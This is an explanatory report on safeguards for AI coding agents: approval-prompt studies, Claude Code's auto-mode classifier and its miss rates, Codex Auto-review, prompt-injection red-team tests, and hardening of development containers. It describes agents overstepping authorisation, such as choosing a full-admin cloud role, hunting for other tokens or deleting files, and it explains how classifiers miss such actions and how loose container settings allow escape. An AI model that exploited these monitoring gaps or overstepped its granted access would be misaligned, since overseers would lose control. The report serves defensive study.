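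It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with an allow rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; in the second, about 24% of active users had such broad rules. Either way, a large minority of users had given up most of the protection of prompts, at least in modes that apply these rules (auto mode does not).

Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 25% figure doesn't show how many developers let an agent act unchecked on their own machines. A small group of heavy users could account for many of those sessions, and some may have run inside containers, as Anthropic advises.

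These settings limit what a better prompt can achieve, because even a prompt that explains a command clearly has no effect in a session where it never appears.

### Prompts organised by consequence

More information can help people use approval prompts. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. The first design was the conventional prompt, the second and third each added information, and the fourth, which performed best, rearranged it.

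| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

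In the invoice example, the last design quoted the user's restriction and stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, with links to the steps supporting that statement. The user had to decide whether sending the file would break the restriction.

Most of the improvement between the first design and the last, 22.5 of 30.8 percentage points, came from giving people more facts. The effect of reorganising the facts is less certain. After adjustment, the last design reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval includes zero effect, ranging from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

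People still approved 29 of the 120 harmful requests they saw with the best design. In seven of these, the violation was visible in the request itself. The design also did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, with people approving 7 of 30 such requests under each. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed to explain a long chain.

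The volunteers also saw only correct statements. In a separate test, the monitoring software that would produce such statements identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Nobody has tested whether people would notice an incorrect statement from this system or trust it more than their own reading.

A request in these scenarios usually contains a recipient, a file or a price. A shell command is harder to summarize accurately because the agent program may not know which files a script will change until the script runs.

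### Reviewing changes after the command runs

One solution is to let the command run on a provisional version of the files. The researchers who collected the 290 reports built a system for this called YoloFS, which sits between the agent and the disk and keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files. After each command, the agent sees which files the command created, changed or deleted, and can restore an earlier version. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. In the `make clean` example, the deletion of `notes.bak` would appear in the list of changes while the original was still on the disk.

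Discarding a program's changes to files does not make a password secret again once the program has read it. YoloFS therefore asks the user before a command reads from sensitive locations such as the home directory, and the prompt names the file rather than the command. YoloFS covers only files, not actions on other systems.

Tests of YoloFS used 11 small projects in which an ordinary command, such as a code check or a build, also destroyed or overwrote files. Claude Code on its own failed to prevent the damage in 10 of them. With YoloFS, the real files remained intact in all 11 until the final review, and the agent detected and reversed the damage itself in eight. In one of those eight, a code check deleted two files, and the agent identified the deletions as unusual and undid them.

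In the other three projects, the agent accepted the harmful changes because they looked like part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this to be normal. The researchers count these cases as correctable because the user could still reject the changes. But the test had no human participants, so it doesn't show that a user would notice the harmful changes. A long list of changes at the end of a session could well cause the same fatigue as a long series of prompts. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier to spot.

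On 112 simple file tasks, YoloFS required an average of 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the success rate was almost the same. Codex also averaged 0.4, because of its sandbox. The automated test program chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, so a more cautious user would see more prompts.

### Permissions with a narrower scope

Li and colleagues tried to make standing permissions safer. Their system, ConLeash, offers several versions of "always allow", such as permission to read one file, one folder or a larger part of the project. It asks again if the agent goes beyond the chosen limit. Users can also write absolute rules in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending a tax form to anyone.

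Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and a conventional design whose "always allow" option covered a whole tool. They chose "always allow" for 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the conventional design. Each standing permission in ConLeash had a limit, so the higher rate is less concerning than it would normally be. ConLeash ran 41.9% of the agent's actions without a new prompt because an earlier permission covered them. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

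These results mainly show that people will use scoped permissions. They are weaker evidence on whether people choose suitable limits or refuse harmful requests when the system asks again. Before the test, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "always allow" to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Someone who wants to get rid of prompts could choose the broadest option every time.

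ConLeash also made errors. It failed to enforce 3 of the 48 rules that participants wrote, including "don't touch my photos", which was too vague for it to interpret. When Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, the system missed 13 of 291 actions that went beyond an earlier permission. The researchers used their own definition of a limit to decide which actions counted, so an independent assessment might find more misses. Permissions do not expire, because the system cannot express a condition such as "allow for today". It also classifies each action before it runs, so it would probably have the same difficulty with `make clean` as a human reviewer.

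Standing permissions depend on people being willing to decide in advance, and Yan's experiment suggests that many are not. Participants who set rules in advance chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The share of unauthorised actions blocked was an estimated 20.1 percentage points lower under these rules than under individual approval. Of the 148 unauthorised actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked, so overly generous rules were not the main cause. Only 16 rules said "never", but they blocked 31 unauthorised actions without relying on anyone's attention at the time.

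## Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier in place of the prompt

Auto mode gives most approval decisions to a classifier, a language model used only to allow or block proposed actions. The rest of the working cycle stays the same. An allowed action runs with whatever access the session has, because auto mode is not a sandbox.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic divides actions into three tiers. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and code search, run immediately, as do actions that match the user's own narrow allow rules. The agent can also write and edit files inside the project folder without review, because checking every routine edit would slow the work and developers can inspect the edits later in version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the project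 folder.

Commands that match a broad allow rule would never reach the classifier. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code therefore suspends rules that allow any shell command, any use of an interpreter such as Python, or any script started through a package manager. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic says its list of such rules is incomplete, so a rule that is broader than it looks may still apply.

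The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass it. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons step by step about the same input before deciding.

In the March 2026 design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not argue for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had already approved it. It also removed the results of earlier tool calls, because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it caught more of them but also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

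Without the results, the classifier can't check where the agent got an ID that the user never mentioned. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", for example, it may have found that ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better resistance to prompt injection.

The classifier's instructions are to judge what a command does rather than how it is worded. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can evaluate the script, because its text is in the tool call that wrote the file. This is an improvement on a prompt that shows only the command line, but it helps less with a command like `make clean`, where somebody else wrote the script and the agent may never have opened it. Even if the agent had read the script, the text would be in the tool results, which Claude Code removes from the classifier's input.

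The instructions also tell the classifier to treat anything the user did not ask for as unauthorised. Anthropic reports an internal case in which a user asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode caught the mismatch. More than twenty default rules cover other dangers, such as irreversible deletion, disabled logging and code pushed straight to a project's main branch. By default, the classifier treats only the repository the agent is working in as trusted, but an organisation can add its own servers and storage.

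A separate probe scans tool results for prompt injection before they reach the main model. If a result looks suspicious, the probe adds a warning but still passes the result on. A successful attack has to redirect the main model despite the warning, and the classifier then has to accept the resulting action as what the user wanted.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the process instead.

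By August 2026, Anthropic had changed the classifier so that it receives the state of the repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and checks whether the destination of a push is public or private. Anthropic also added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside service. The classifier should block these even when the user asks for them, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

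### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic measured two kinds of error, harmless actions that the classifier blocked and dangerous ones that it allowed. The second is its miss rate.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls from employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
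| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable by cutting the share of harmless calls that are blocked from about one in 12 to one in 250. But it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage flagged, which more than doubles the miss rate on overeager actions.

The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. For the synthetic data leaks, the same calculation gives a narrower range of 4.4% to 7.3%. In the later study with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier missed 11% of the planted commands, which is within the 9% to 30% range, although those commands were all clearly dangerous.

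The selection of the 52 cases may also make the classifier look better than it is. They came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone or something flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes harmful steps that went unnoticed, which could well be the ones that most resemble ordinary work.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly counted it as authorised by the user. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes awaiting review), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the branch's history on the shared server. The classifier treats the request to tidy up as permission for the overwrite. It can make a similar mistake when the user approved a comparable action earlier in the session.

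Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. A classifier that required explicit consent for every step would block much of the work that users want done.

### Ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on exactly this kind of request. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts for four maintenance tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Some prompts name the target exactly, while others are as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". A fixed rule defines which targets each user has authorised, and the agent must leave alone similar targets placed next to them.

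The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode in April 2026 and checked each of the 253 actions that changed something.

| Route | Unauthorised actions | Of these, allowed | Authorised actions | Of these, blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Edits to project files, not reviewed | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| Total | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

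More than a third of the unauthorised actions never reached the classifier because the agent made them by editing files in the project folder, which are exempt from its checks. That share depends heavily on how the researchers built the test. In their simulated systems, a project file stood in for the job queue or the cloud storage, and the agent often edited that file when it could not find the usual command. Editing a local file would not delete anything from a real storage service. The exemption is a more realistic concern in projects where files control live systems, such as a repository that holds a team's server configuration. It was still in place in Claude Code 2.1.288, the version that *Shall We Approve?* (2026) used to test several approval systems.

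The storage task accounts for 49 of the 51 unreviewed violations. Without that task, auto mode would still have allowed 37 of 58 unauthorised actions, or 64%, so the file edits don't explain most of the problem.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their results with Anthropic's 17%, because every prompt in AmPermBench tests the limits of what the user authorised, which ordinary work does much less often. They also tested only one model and ran each prompt once. Another language model graded the actions, although a human checker agreed with 44 of 50 grades.

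Auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the prompt named a single target and 77.6% when it described a wide group. The mix of tasks explains part of this difference. Still, a command that deletes a colleague's branch looks much like one that deletes the user's own, and the classifier does not receive the earlier results that might show who owns the branch.

The net benefit in this test was small. The agent safely completed 29.7% of the 128 tasks in bypass mode and 32.8% in auto mode. That is a difference of four tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

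*Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access various agent defences leave open, found that auto mode allowed every call presented when the user's message explicitly asked for it. This is mostly by design, since the classifier uses the user's messages as evidence of consent. However, auto mode therefore offers little protection to a user who asks for the wrong thing, except perhaps where a hard deny applies.

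### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Codex runs commands inside the sandbox without review, and a second agent reviews only requests to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. In manual mode, the user would have been prompted about the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

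The two products therefore leave different actions unreviewed. In Claude Code, a shell command that deletes the only copy of a file in the project folder would normally go to the classifier. Codex's Auto-review would never receive that command because the sandbox permits the deletion. However, the Codex sandbox still restricts the commands run inside it even if the reviewer makes a mistake about another action.

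In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When the researchers added other injection categories, such as deletion and tampering, the second figure fell to 90.2%. They consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions and auto mode's 17% don't show which reviewer is better, because OpenAI generated its cases and Anthropic collected real ones.

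Trębacz and colleagues also found cases in which Auto-review could be misled into approving a command. They don't expect such a system to provide firm guarantees. In its product documentation, *Auto-review*, OpenAI tells users to treat the feature as an addition to good sandbox design and monitoring.

### Evidence from real sessions

In its August 2026 post, Anthropic also analysed sessions from May and June that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, which Anthropic illustrates with deleted rows in a production database.

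Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are real sessions with real consequences, unlike those in the paid-tester study. However, users chose their own mode, and Anthropic had been advising them to review high-stakes work by hand. Those who followed that advice would have added more work on production databases to the manual group, which alone could explain part of the difference.

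The figures also cover only flagged sessions. If the pipeline flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily, perhaps because they contained blocked actions, the 2.4% would be low for a reason unrelated to safety. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions or explain what triggers a flag. The result is consistent with a benefit from auto mode but is weak evidence for the size of that benefit.

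### Tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the repository. Apollo then tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

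The classifier caught about half of those unseen attacks that it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over all the attacks, including the ones Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the classifier had also missed 12% of the unseen attacks at first, it would now miss about 8% of them, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic cautions that the 12% and 7% rates don't apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic does not say whether it paid for this work.

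Anthropic commissioned the second test, in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as a data leak or financial fraud.

| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
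| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Full Access | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But Claude resisted nearly all the attacks in bypass mode too, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. The test is good evidence that these models resist this set of attacks, but it provides very little evidence about the classifier.

It gives clearer evidence of a benefit for Codex. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was about 70% lower with Auto-review than with Full Access, which removes both the sandbox and the review, so some of the reduction may come from the sandbox.

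Repeating a scenario ten times adds less information than testing ten different ones. Even with no success in 72 scenarios, attacks could still succeed at least once in ten attempts in about 4% of similar scenarios. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models in the test, as a determined attacker might. It also used its own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension.

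The Codex result applies to version 0.144.5, which was current in mid-July. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before the August post and that this could change the result.

### When the reviewer refers decisions to a person

Yan's experiment with people outside the software industry included a different kind of automated reviewer. For one group of 44 participants, a model allowed 8 of the agent's 18 actions and referred the other 10, including all 7 unauthorised ones, to the participant.

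The model flagged all seven unauthorised actions, but participants then approved them 46.1% of the time. The arrangement therefore blocked 53.9% of unauthorised actions, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by people who reviewed everything. It blocked more than the rules that users wrote in advance, which stopped about 40%, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

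If the model's warnings had been final, they would have stopped all seven unauthorised actions, but also three of the 11 actions that the task required. Claude Code is closer to this arrangement because a blocked agent normally looks for another route. But Claude sometimes asks the user for permission after a block, and the outcome then depends on the user's attention again.

### How far the default has spread

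Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview available only on the Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that an administrator had to approve it first and that it did not work on other companies' cloud platforms. On August 14 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise and API customers still had to turn it on.

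That exception no longer applies to the most common ways of using the program. According to Anthropic's documentation, from version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode by default on every plan. On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would also become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, which extends it beyond coding. Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, a blog post of November 23, also describes it as the default on every Claude Code plan.

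Users can still choose another mode, and administrators can set a different default or turn auto mode off. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code ignores a request for auto mode in a repository's own settings, and if those settings request bypass mode, the session starts in Manual. A stranger therefore can't choose the safeguards for a developer who opens their repository.

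The wider default probably increases how much work agents do unattended. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Even if dangerous actions rose by the same proportion, a classifier that misses 17% of them would let through far fewer than the paid testers did.

### Reviewing high-stakes changes by hand

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when a change to production infrastructure is high-stakes. Its March post also warned that auto mode is not a substitute for careful review on such systems. A single harmful action that the classifier misses there can do more damage than many hours of saved time are worth. Such changes are also rare enough that a developer can give each one proper attention, and the developer may have information that the classifier lacks, such as which database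 customers are using.

AmPermBench gives some support to this advice. When a prompt concerned production systems or other high-impact targets, auto mode blocked 34.8% of authorised actions, compared with 9.2% for low-impact targets. It still allowed 74.7% of unauthorised actions in the high-impact cases. Ji and colleagues suggest that asking for confirmation could work better than refusing when a risky action may be authorised.

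Users can already require a prompt for particular commands. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, deny rules and explicit "ask" rules apply before the classifier. A team could require a prompt for its deployment command and leave routine commands to auto mode. These prompts would be rare, which should limit habituation, but the person approving them would still need to see what the deployment will change. A rule that matches the command's text also may not apply if the agent runs a script that starts the deployment.

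## Development containers and the settings that weaken them

People and classifiers both miss some dangerous commands, and the damage then depends on what those commands can reach. A development container limits that reach by running the coding agent and the developer's tools apart from the rest of the machine. How well this works depends on the container's settings, which developers have practical reasons to loosen.

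Anthropic's *Development containers* describes an example container that the company publishes with Claude Code and offers for running the agent in bypass mode. Anthropic calls it a working example rather than a maintained base image and expects developers to adapt it.

### Anthropic's example container

The example consists of three files. `devcontainer.json` lists the folders to mount and the container's privileges. The `Dockerfile` defines the container's image and installs the development tools and Claude Code in it. `init-firewall.sh` sets the network rules. An editor such as VS Code reads `devcontainer.json`, starts the container and connects to it. The developer still sees the editor on the host, but the terminal, build tools and Claude Code run inside the container.

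Claude Code runs there as an ordinary user, `node`, rather than as root, the Linux administrator account. The Dockerfile lets `node` run only the firewall setup script as root without a password. The firewall can therefore start with the container without giving the agent general control over the network rules.

The firewall blocks all outgoing traffic except to the domains that Claude Code and the development tools need. According to an earlier edition of Anthropic's page, it also permits outgoing SSH connections and DNS lookups. Setting network rules requires extra privileges, so the example gives the container the Linux capabilities `NET_ADMIN` and `NET_RAW`.

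The project folder is a bind mount, so the container and the host share the same files. The developer sees the agent's edits immediately and doesn't need to copy them back.

The agent's login is stored in the container too. Rebuilding the container normally discards its home directory, so the developer would have to sign in again each time. To avoid this, the example keeps the `~/.claude` directory in a named volume, which Docker stores separately from the container. This directory holds the authentication token, user settings and session history. The example creates a separate volume for each container. A simpler snippet in the same documentation shares one volume across all repositories, which would let an agent in one project read the session history of the others.

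### Why Anthropic offers it for bypass mode

Anthropic says a developer can use bypass mode here because the container confines the agent's commands and the agent doesn't run as root. Claude Code won't start in bypass mode if root launches it. The container also encloses the whole agent program, not just its shell commands. Anthropic says that a configuration like this one supports unattended work because the firewall blocks network traffic that nobody approved.

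The developer gives up the chance to stop a harmful action and relies on the container to limit its effects. This works well only for some accidents. If the agent deletes its own home directory inside the container, a rebuild restores the tools. But if it deletes uncommitted work in the project folder, that work is also gone from the host, because the container and the host share one copy.

A developer can also use auto mode inside the container, so the classifier and the container each limit what the other lets through. Anthropic treats isolation as an extra protection rather than a requirement for unattended work in auto mode.

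Developers usually loosen a container because something they need doesn't work inside it. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), large frontier models told to escape from containers usually succeeded when the containers had common configuration faults. An agent fixing a test hasn't been told to escape, but injected instructions could direct it to.

### Mounting the Docker socket

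A developer may want the agent to build container images or start a test database in a second container. Both tasks require Docker, which runs on the host and receives commands through a special file called the Docker socket. If the developer mounts that file in the development container, Docker commands work inside the container.

Mounting the Docker socket inside a development container removes most of the boundary between the container and the host. Docker normally runs with administrator rights and controls which files and privileges every container receives. Any program that can use the socket shares that control. Strict settings on the agent's own container don't restrict what Docker does at the agent's request. Mounting the socket read-only does little to help, because programs can still send commands through it.

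It is safer to leave the socket out. The security company Trail of Bits publishes another container for bypass mode, *Claude Code in a devcontainer*, which does not mount the socket by default. If the agent only needs a test database, the developer can start one from the host and let the agent connect over the network.

Building images is harder to replace. Running a second copy of Docker inside the development container usually requires privileged mode, which weakens the container in a different way. Rootless container software runs under the developer's account rather than as administrator, so an agent that controls it can do less damage, but it can still read the developer's own files. For an agent that regularly builds images, a microVM with its own copy of Docker is probably a better choice than any of these.

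### Running the container in privileged mode

Root inside an ordinary container is weaker than root on the host because Docker withholds many of the kernel's administrative powers, which Linux calls capabilities. Privileged mode gives the container all of them, along with access to the host's devices, including its disks. It also turns off several filters that would otherwise block risky requests to the kernel. People tend to use this mode when a tool fails with a permission error, since one setting makes the error go away.

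The limits that kept the container's root user away from the host are mostly gone, although the container may look as isolated as before because it still has its own view of files and processes. An agent that runs as an ordinary user can't use most of the resulting powers directly, so the risk is much greater if the agent can also become root.

US defence guidance reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025) requires a container platform to refuse, by default, to start a container that requests privileged resources. If the container needs them, someone must approve the request and write a new policy for that container. The guidance gives the host's `/etc` and `/usr` directories and the kernel's namespaces as examples of resources to protect.

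A developer working alone can also find out which capability the tool lacks and add only that one. Anthropic's example container adds only the two capabilities its firewall needs. Both are optional, since Anthropic says developers can leave out the firewall script and rely on their own network controls.

Running Claude Code's command sandbox inside a container as a second layer can give developers another reason to use privileged mode. In an unprivileged container, the sandbox needs the `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting, which makes it weaker. Using this setting still seems better than making the container privileged, because the container is the boundary that protects the host.

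### Mounting host folders with write access

Each host folder that a developer mounts in the container is an exception to the separation between the container's files and the host's. If the mount is writable, the agent can change or delete the folder's files on the host. This puts little at risk if the folder holds test images, but write access to a system directory could let the agent change how the host runs.

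*NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) summarises the US standards institute's advice that containers should not be able to mount sensitive directories, particularly those the system uses to enforce its security rules. Tenable's *5.6 Ensure sensitive host system directories are not mounted on containers* reproduces a similar check from a widely used Docker benchmark. It lists nine directories, including `/etc`, `/usr` and `/dev`, and warns especially against mounting them with write access.

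These recommendations are less complete for a developer's laptop than for a server. The benchmark's list covers users' home directories only by including `/`, the top-level directory that contains everything else. On a laptop, the home directory usually holds SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser data and other projects, so mounting it could do as much harm as mounting `/etc`.

Trail of Bits warns against mounting the home directory and suggests a small "drop folder" for passing files into the container. Its helper command makes every mounted folder writable unless the user adds `--readonly`.

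Mounting a folder read-only stops an agent from changing the files in it but not from leaking them. One example in the Trail of Bits instructions mounts a folder called `secrets` this way. An agent in that container could read the secrets and send them out, because the container has full outgoing network access by default. Secrets are therefore safer outside the container, and read-only access suits reference material the agent needs.

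### Passing in SSH keys and cloud credentials

An agent that pushes code to GitHub or deploys a website needs credentials. The quickest way to provide them is to mount the developer's `~/.ssh` directory or cloud credential file, which gives the container access to every account the developer can reach with those credentials.

This removes the boundary between the container and the developer's other machines and accounts, where the container's settings have no effect. Running the agent as an ordinary user with few capabilities doesn't stop it from using a cloud key to delete a database. An attacker who copies the key can keep using it after the developer deletes the container, until someone revokes the key.

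Credentials in a container can be misused without an attacker, because an agent may go looking for other tokens, as one in Anthropic's incident log did. It will find little if the container holds only the login for its task, but it might find administrator access to a live system if the container holds the developer's full set of cloud credentials.

The firewall only partly compensates, because it permits outgoing SSH connections and the agent could still use a mounted SSH key to log in to other servers.

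Anthropic advises against mounting these files and recommends tokens that cover one repository or expire quickly. If a thief stole a token that could write to one repository for an hour, they would have access to that repository for at most an hour, rather than to every server the developer can reach. The agent could still delete branches in that repository if the token permits it, so a narrow token doesn't replace the protection rules on the shared server.

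Some developers have to put cloud credentials in the container because they use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For them, Anthropic recommends environment variables or the cloud's own identity system instead of a mounted credential file. Variables probably expose less, because a credential file often contains logins for several accounts, while the developer can set a variable for just one. But the agent can still read the variables. GitHub Codespaces, a service that runs development containers in the cloud, automatically makes stored secrets available as environment variables, so its users should check which secrets are there before starting an agent.

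### Leaving passwordless administrator rights

The `sudo` command runs another command as root. In the Trail of Bits container, the user can run any command this way without a password, so the agent can install a missing system package without stopping for help.

Unrestricted `sudo` also lets the agent change the container's internal protections. The Trail of Bits instructions, for example, use `sudo` inside the container to add optional firewall rules, so an agent running as the same user can also change them. Anthropic suggests that organisations apply company policy by copying a file of managed Claude Code settings into a system directory in the container. An ordinary user could not normally edit the file there, but an agent with unrestricted `sudo` could.

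Claude Code refuses to start in bypass mode under the root account, but its check doesn't detect unrestricted `sudo`, which lets the agent become root with its next command.

Administrator rights inside a container do not by themselves give the agent control over the host. Root in an otherwise strict container still lacks the capabilities that Docker withholds and cannot reach unmounted host folders. The danger comes mainly from combining root with other weak settings, since an agent with `sudo` can make full use of privileged mode or a writable system folder. Trail of Bits describes its design as providing filesystem isolation "but not complete sandboxing".

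Anthropic's example is safer in this respect because it grants administrator rights for only one script. When the agent needs another system package, the developer can add it to the Dockerfile and rebuild. Chandramouli and colleagues describe replacing a container with one built from an updated image, instead of changing it while it runs, as the normal way to use containers. A rebuild may take a few minutes, which is a minor delay for a package the project will keep using but more annoying for one the agent will try only once.

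### One container in two configurations

The project is the one from the earlier `npm test` example, with an access token in its `.env` file. In the loose configuration, the developer has made all five changes and has no firewall.

The strict configuration comes mostly from *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026), which describes a setup for running coding agents on one developer's laptop. The setup uses Podman, an alternative to Docker, in rootless mode. Winninger does not discuss mounting SSH or cloud keys, so the row on those keys follows Anthropic's advice.

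| Setting | Loose container: what the agent can reach | Strict container: what the agent can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Container software | Docker socket mounted: Docker on the host, and through it the host's files | Rootless Podman, no socket: no control over other containers |
| Kernel privileges | Privileged mode: the host's devices and most administrative powers | All capabilities dropped: none of these powers |
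| Administrator rights | Unrestricted `sudo`: every file and rule inside the container | Processes can't gain new privileges: only what the agent's own user may access |
| Container's system files | Writable: installed programs and settings | Read-only: can read them but not change them |
| Project on the host | Writable mount: can change or delete the developer's copy | Read-only mount: can read it, but edits a separate copy |
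| Home directory and keys | Mounted: SSH keys, cloud credentials and other projects | Not mounted: none of these |
| Network | Open: the internet and the office network | Proxy with a list of sites: listed sites only, with private networks blocked |
| Computing resources | No limit: can use up the host's memory and processor time | At most 200 processes, with fixed memory and processor limits |
| `.env` file in the project | Readable | Readable |
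| Agent's own login | Readable | Readable if stored in the container |

The largest practical difference is how the agent's work gets back to the developer. In the strict container, the agent makes its own copy of the project with Git and edits that copy. At the end of the day, the developer fetches the agent's branches and chooses which changes to merge. An agent that deletes files by mistake damages only its own copy, but the developer still has to notice a harmful change before merging it.

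Git copies only committed files, and developers normally keep `.env` out of Git, so the agent's copy would not contain it. But the agent can still read the file in the original project folder, which is mounted read-only. To keep the token away from the agent, the developer would have to mount a version of the repository without `.env`.

Adding the strict settings to Anthropic's example would also stop its firewall from starting. The firewall script needs `NET_ADMIN`, which dropping all capabilities removes, and it runs through `sudo`, which a ban on gaining new privileges disables. Winninger avoids the conflict by enforcing the network rules in the host's kernel, outside the container. The container then needs no network privileges, and the agent can't change the rules even if it takes over everything inside. This arrangement is better, but it takes more work to set up than copying the example's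 three files into a repository.

These restrictions also make daily work less convenient. The agent cannot install system packages in a read-only container, a large parallel build might reach the limit of 200 processes, and the developer has to add every new download site to the proxy's list. Some developers would probably loosen the settings again. They may be safer with a moderately strict container whose settings they keep than with a very strict one they soon abandon.

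Winninger calls the setup a prototype rather than a verified system. The paper's experiment tested how well a small model found planted flaws in code, so it provides no evidence about the container's security. The individual settings are standard features with well-understood effects, so there is good reason to expect the strict container to be safer, but this doesn't show by how much.

Winninger also considers containers a weaker boundary than virtual machines. His setup uses a container only when the user and the agent both need the graphics processor, and a virtual machine otherwise. Access to the graphics processor adds the risk that an attack takes over the graphics driver, which would let it escape the container. Winninger recommends basing future versions on NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for coding agents with broader and better-tested features.

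### Who controls the settings

A project's repository usually includes `devcontainer.json`, the file that defines its development container. This gives everyone on a team the same environment, but it also lets a stranger's repository set the container's mounts and privileges. Before opening unfamiliar code in a container, a developer should check the file for the changes described above.

The agent may be able to edit this file too, since it is in the project folder. Trail of Bits mounts the `.devcontainer` folder read-only so that the agent can't change the settings that will apply after the next rebuild.

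Anthropic notes that anyone with write access to the repository can remove the Dockerfile step that installs company policy. It recommends delivering mandatory rules, such as one that disables bypass mode, through Anthropic's server or the company's device management software. Anthropic also points out that Claude Code does not require a container, so using the repository's development container is optional unless the company prevents people from running Claude Code outside it.

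### How common these settings are

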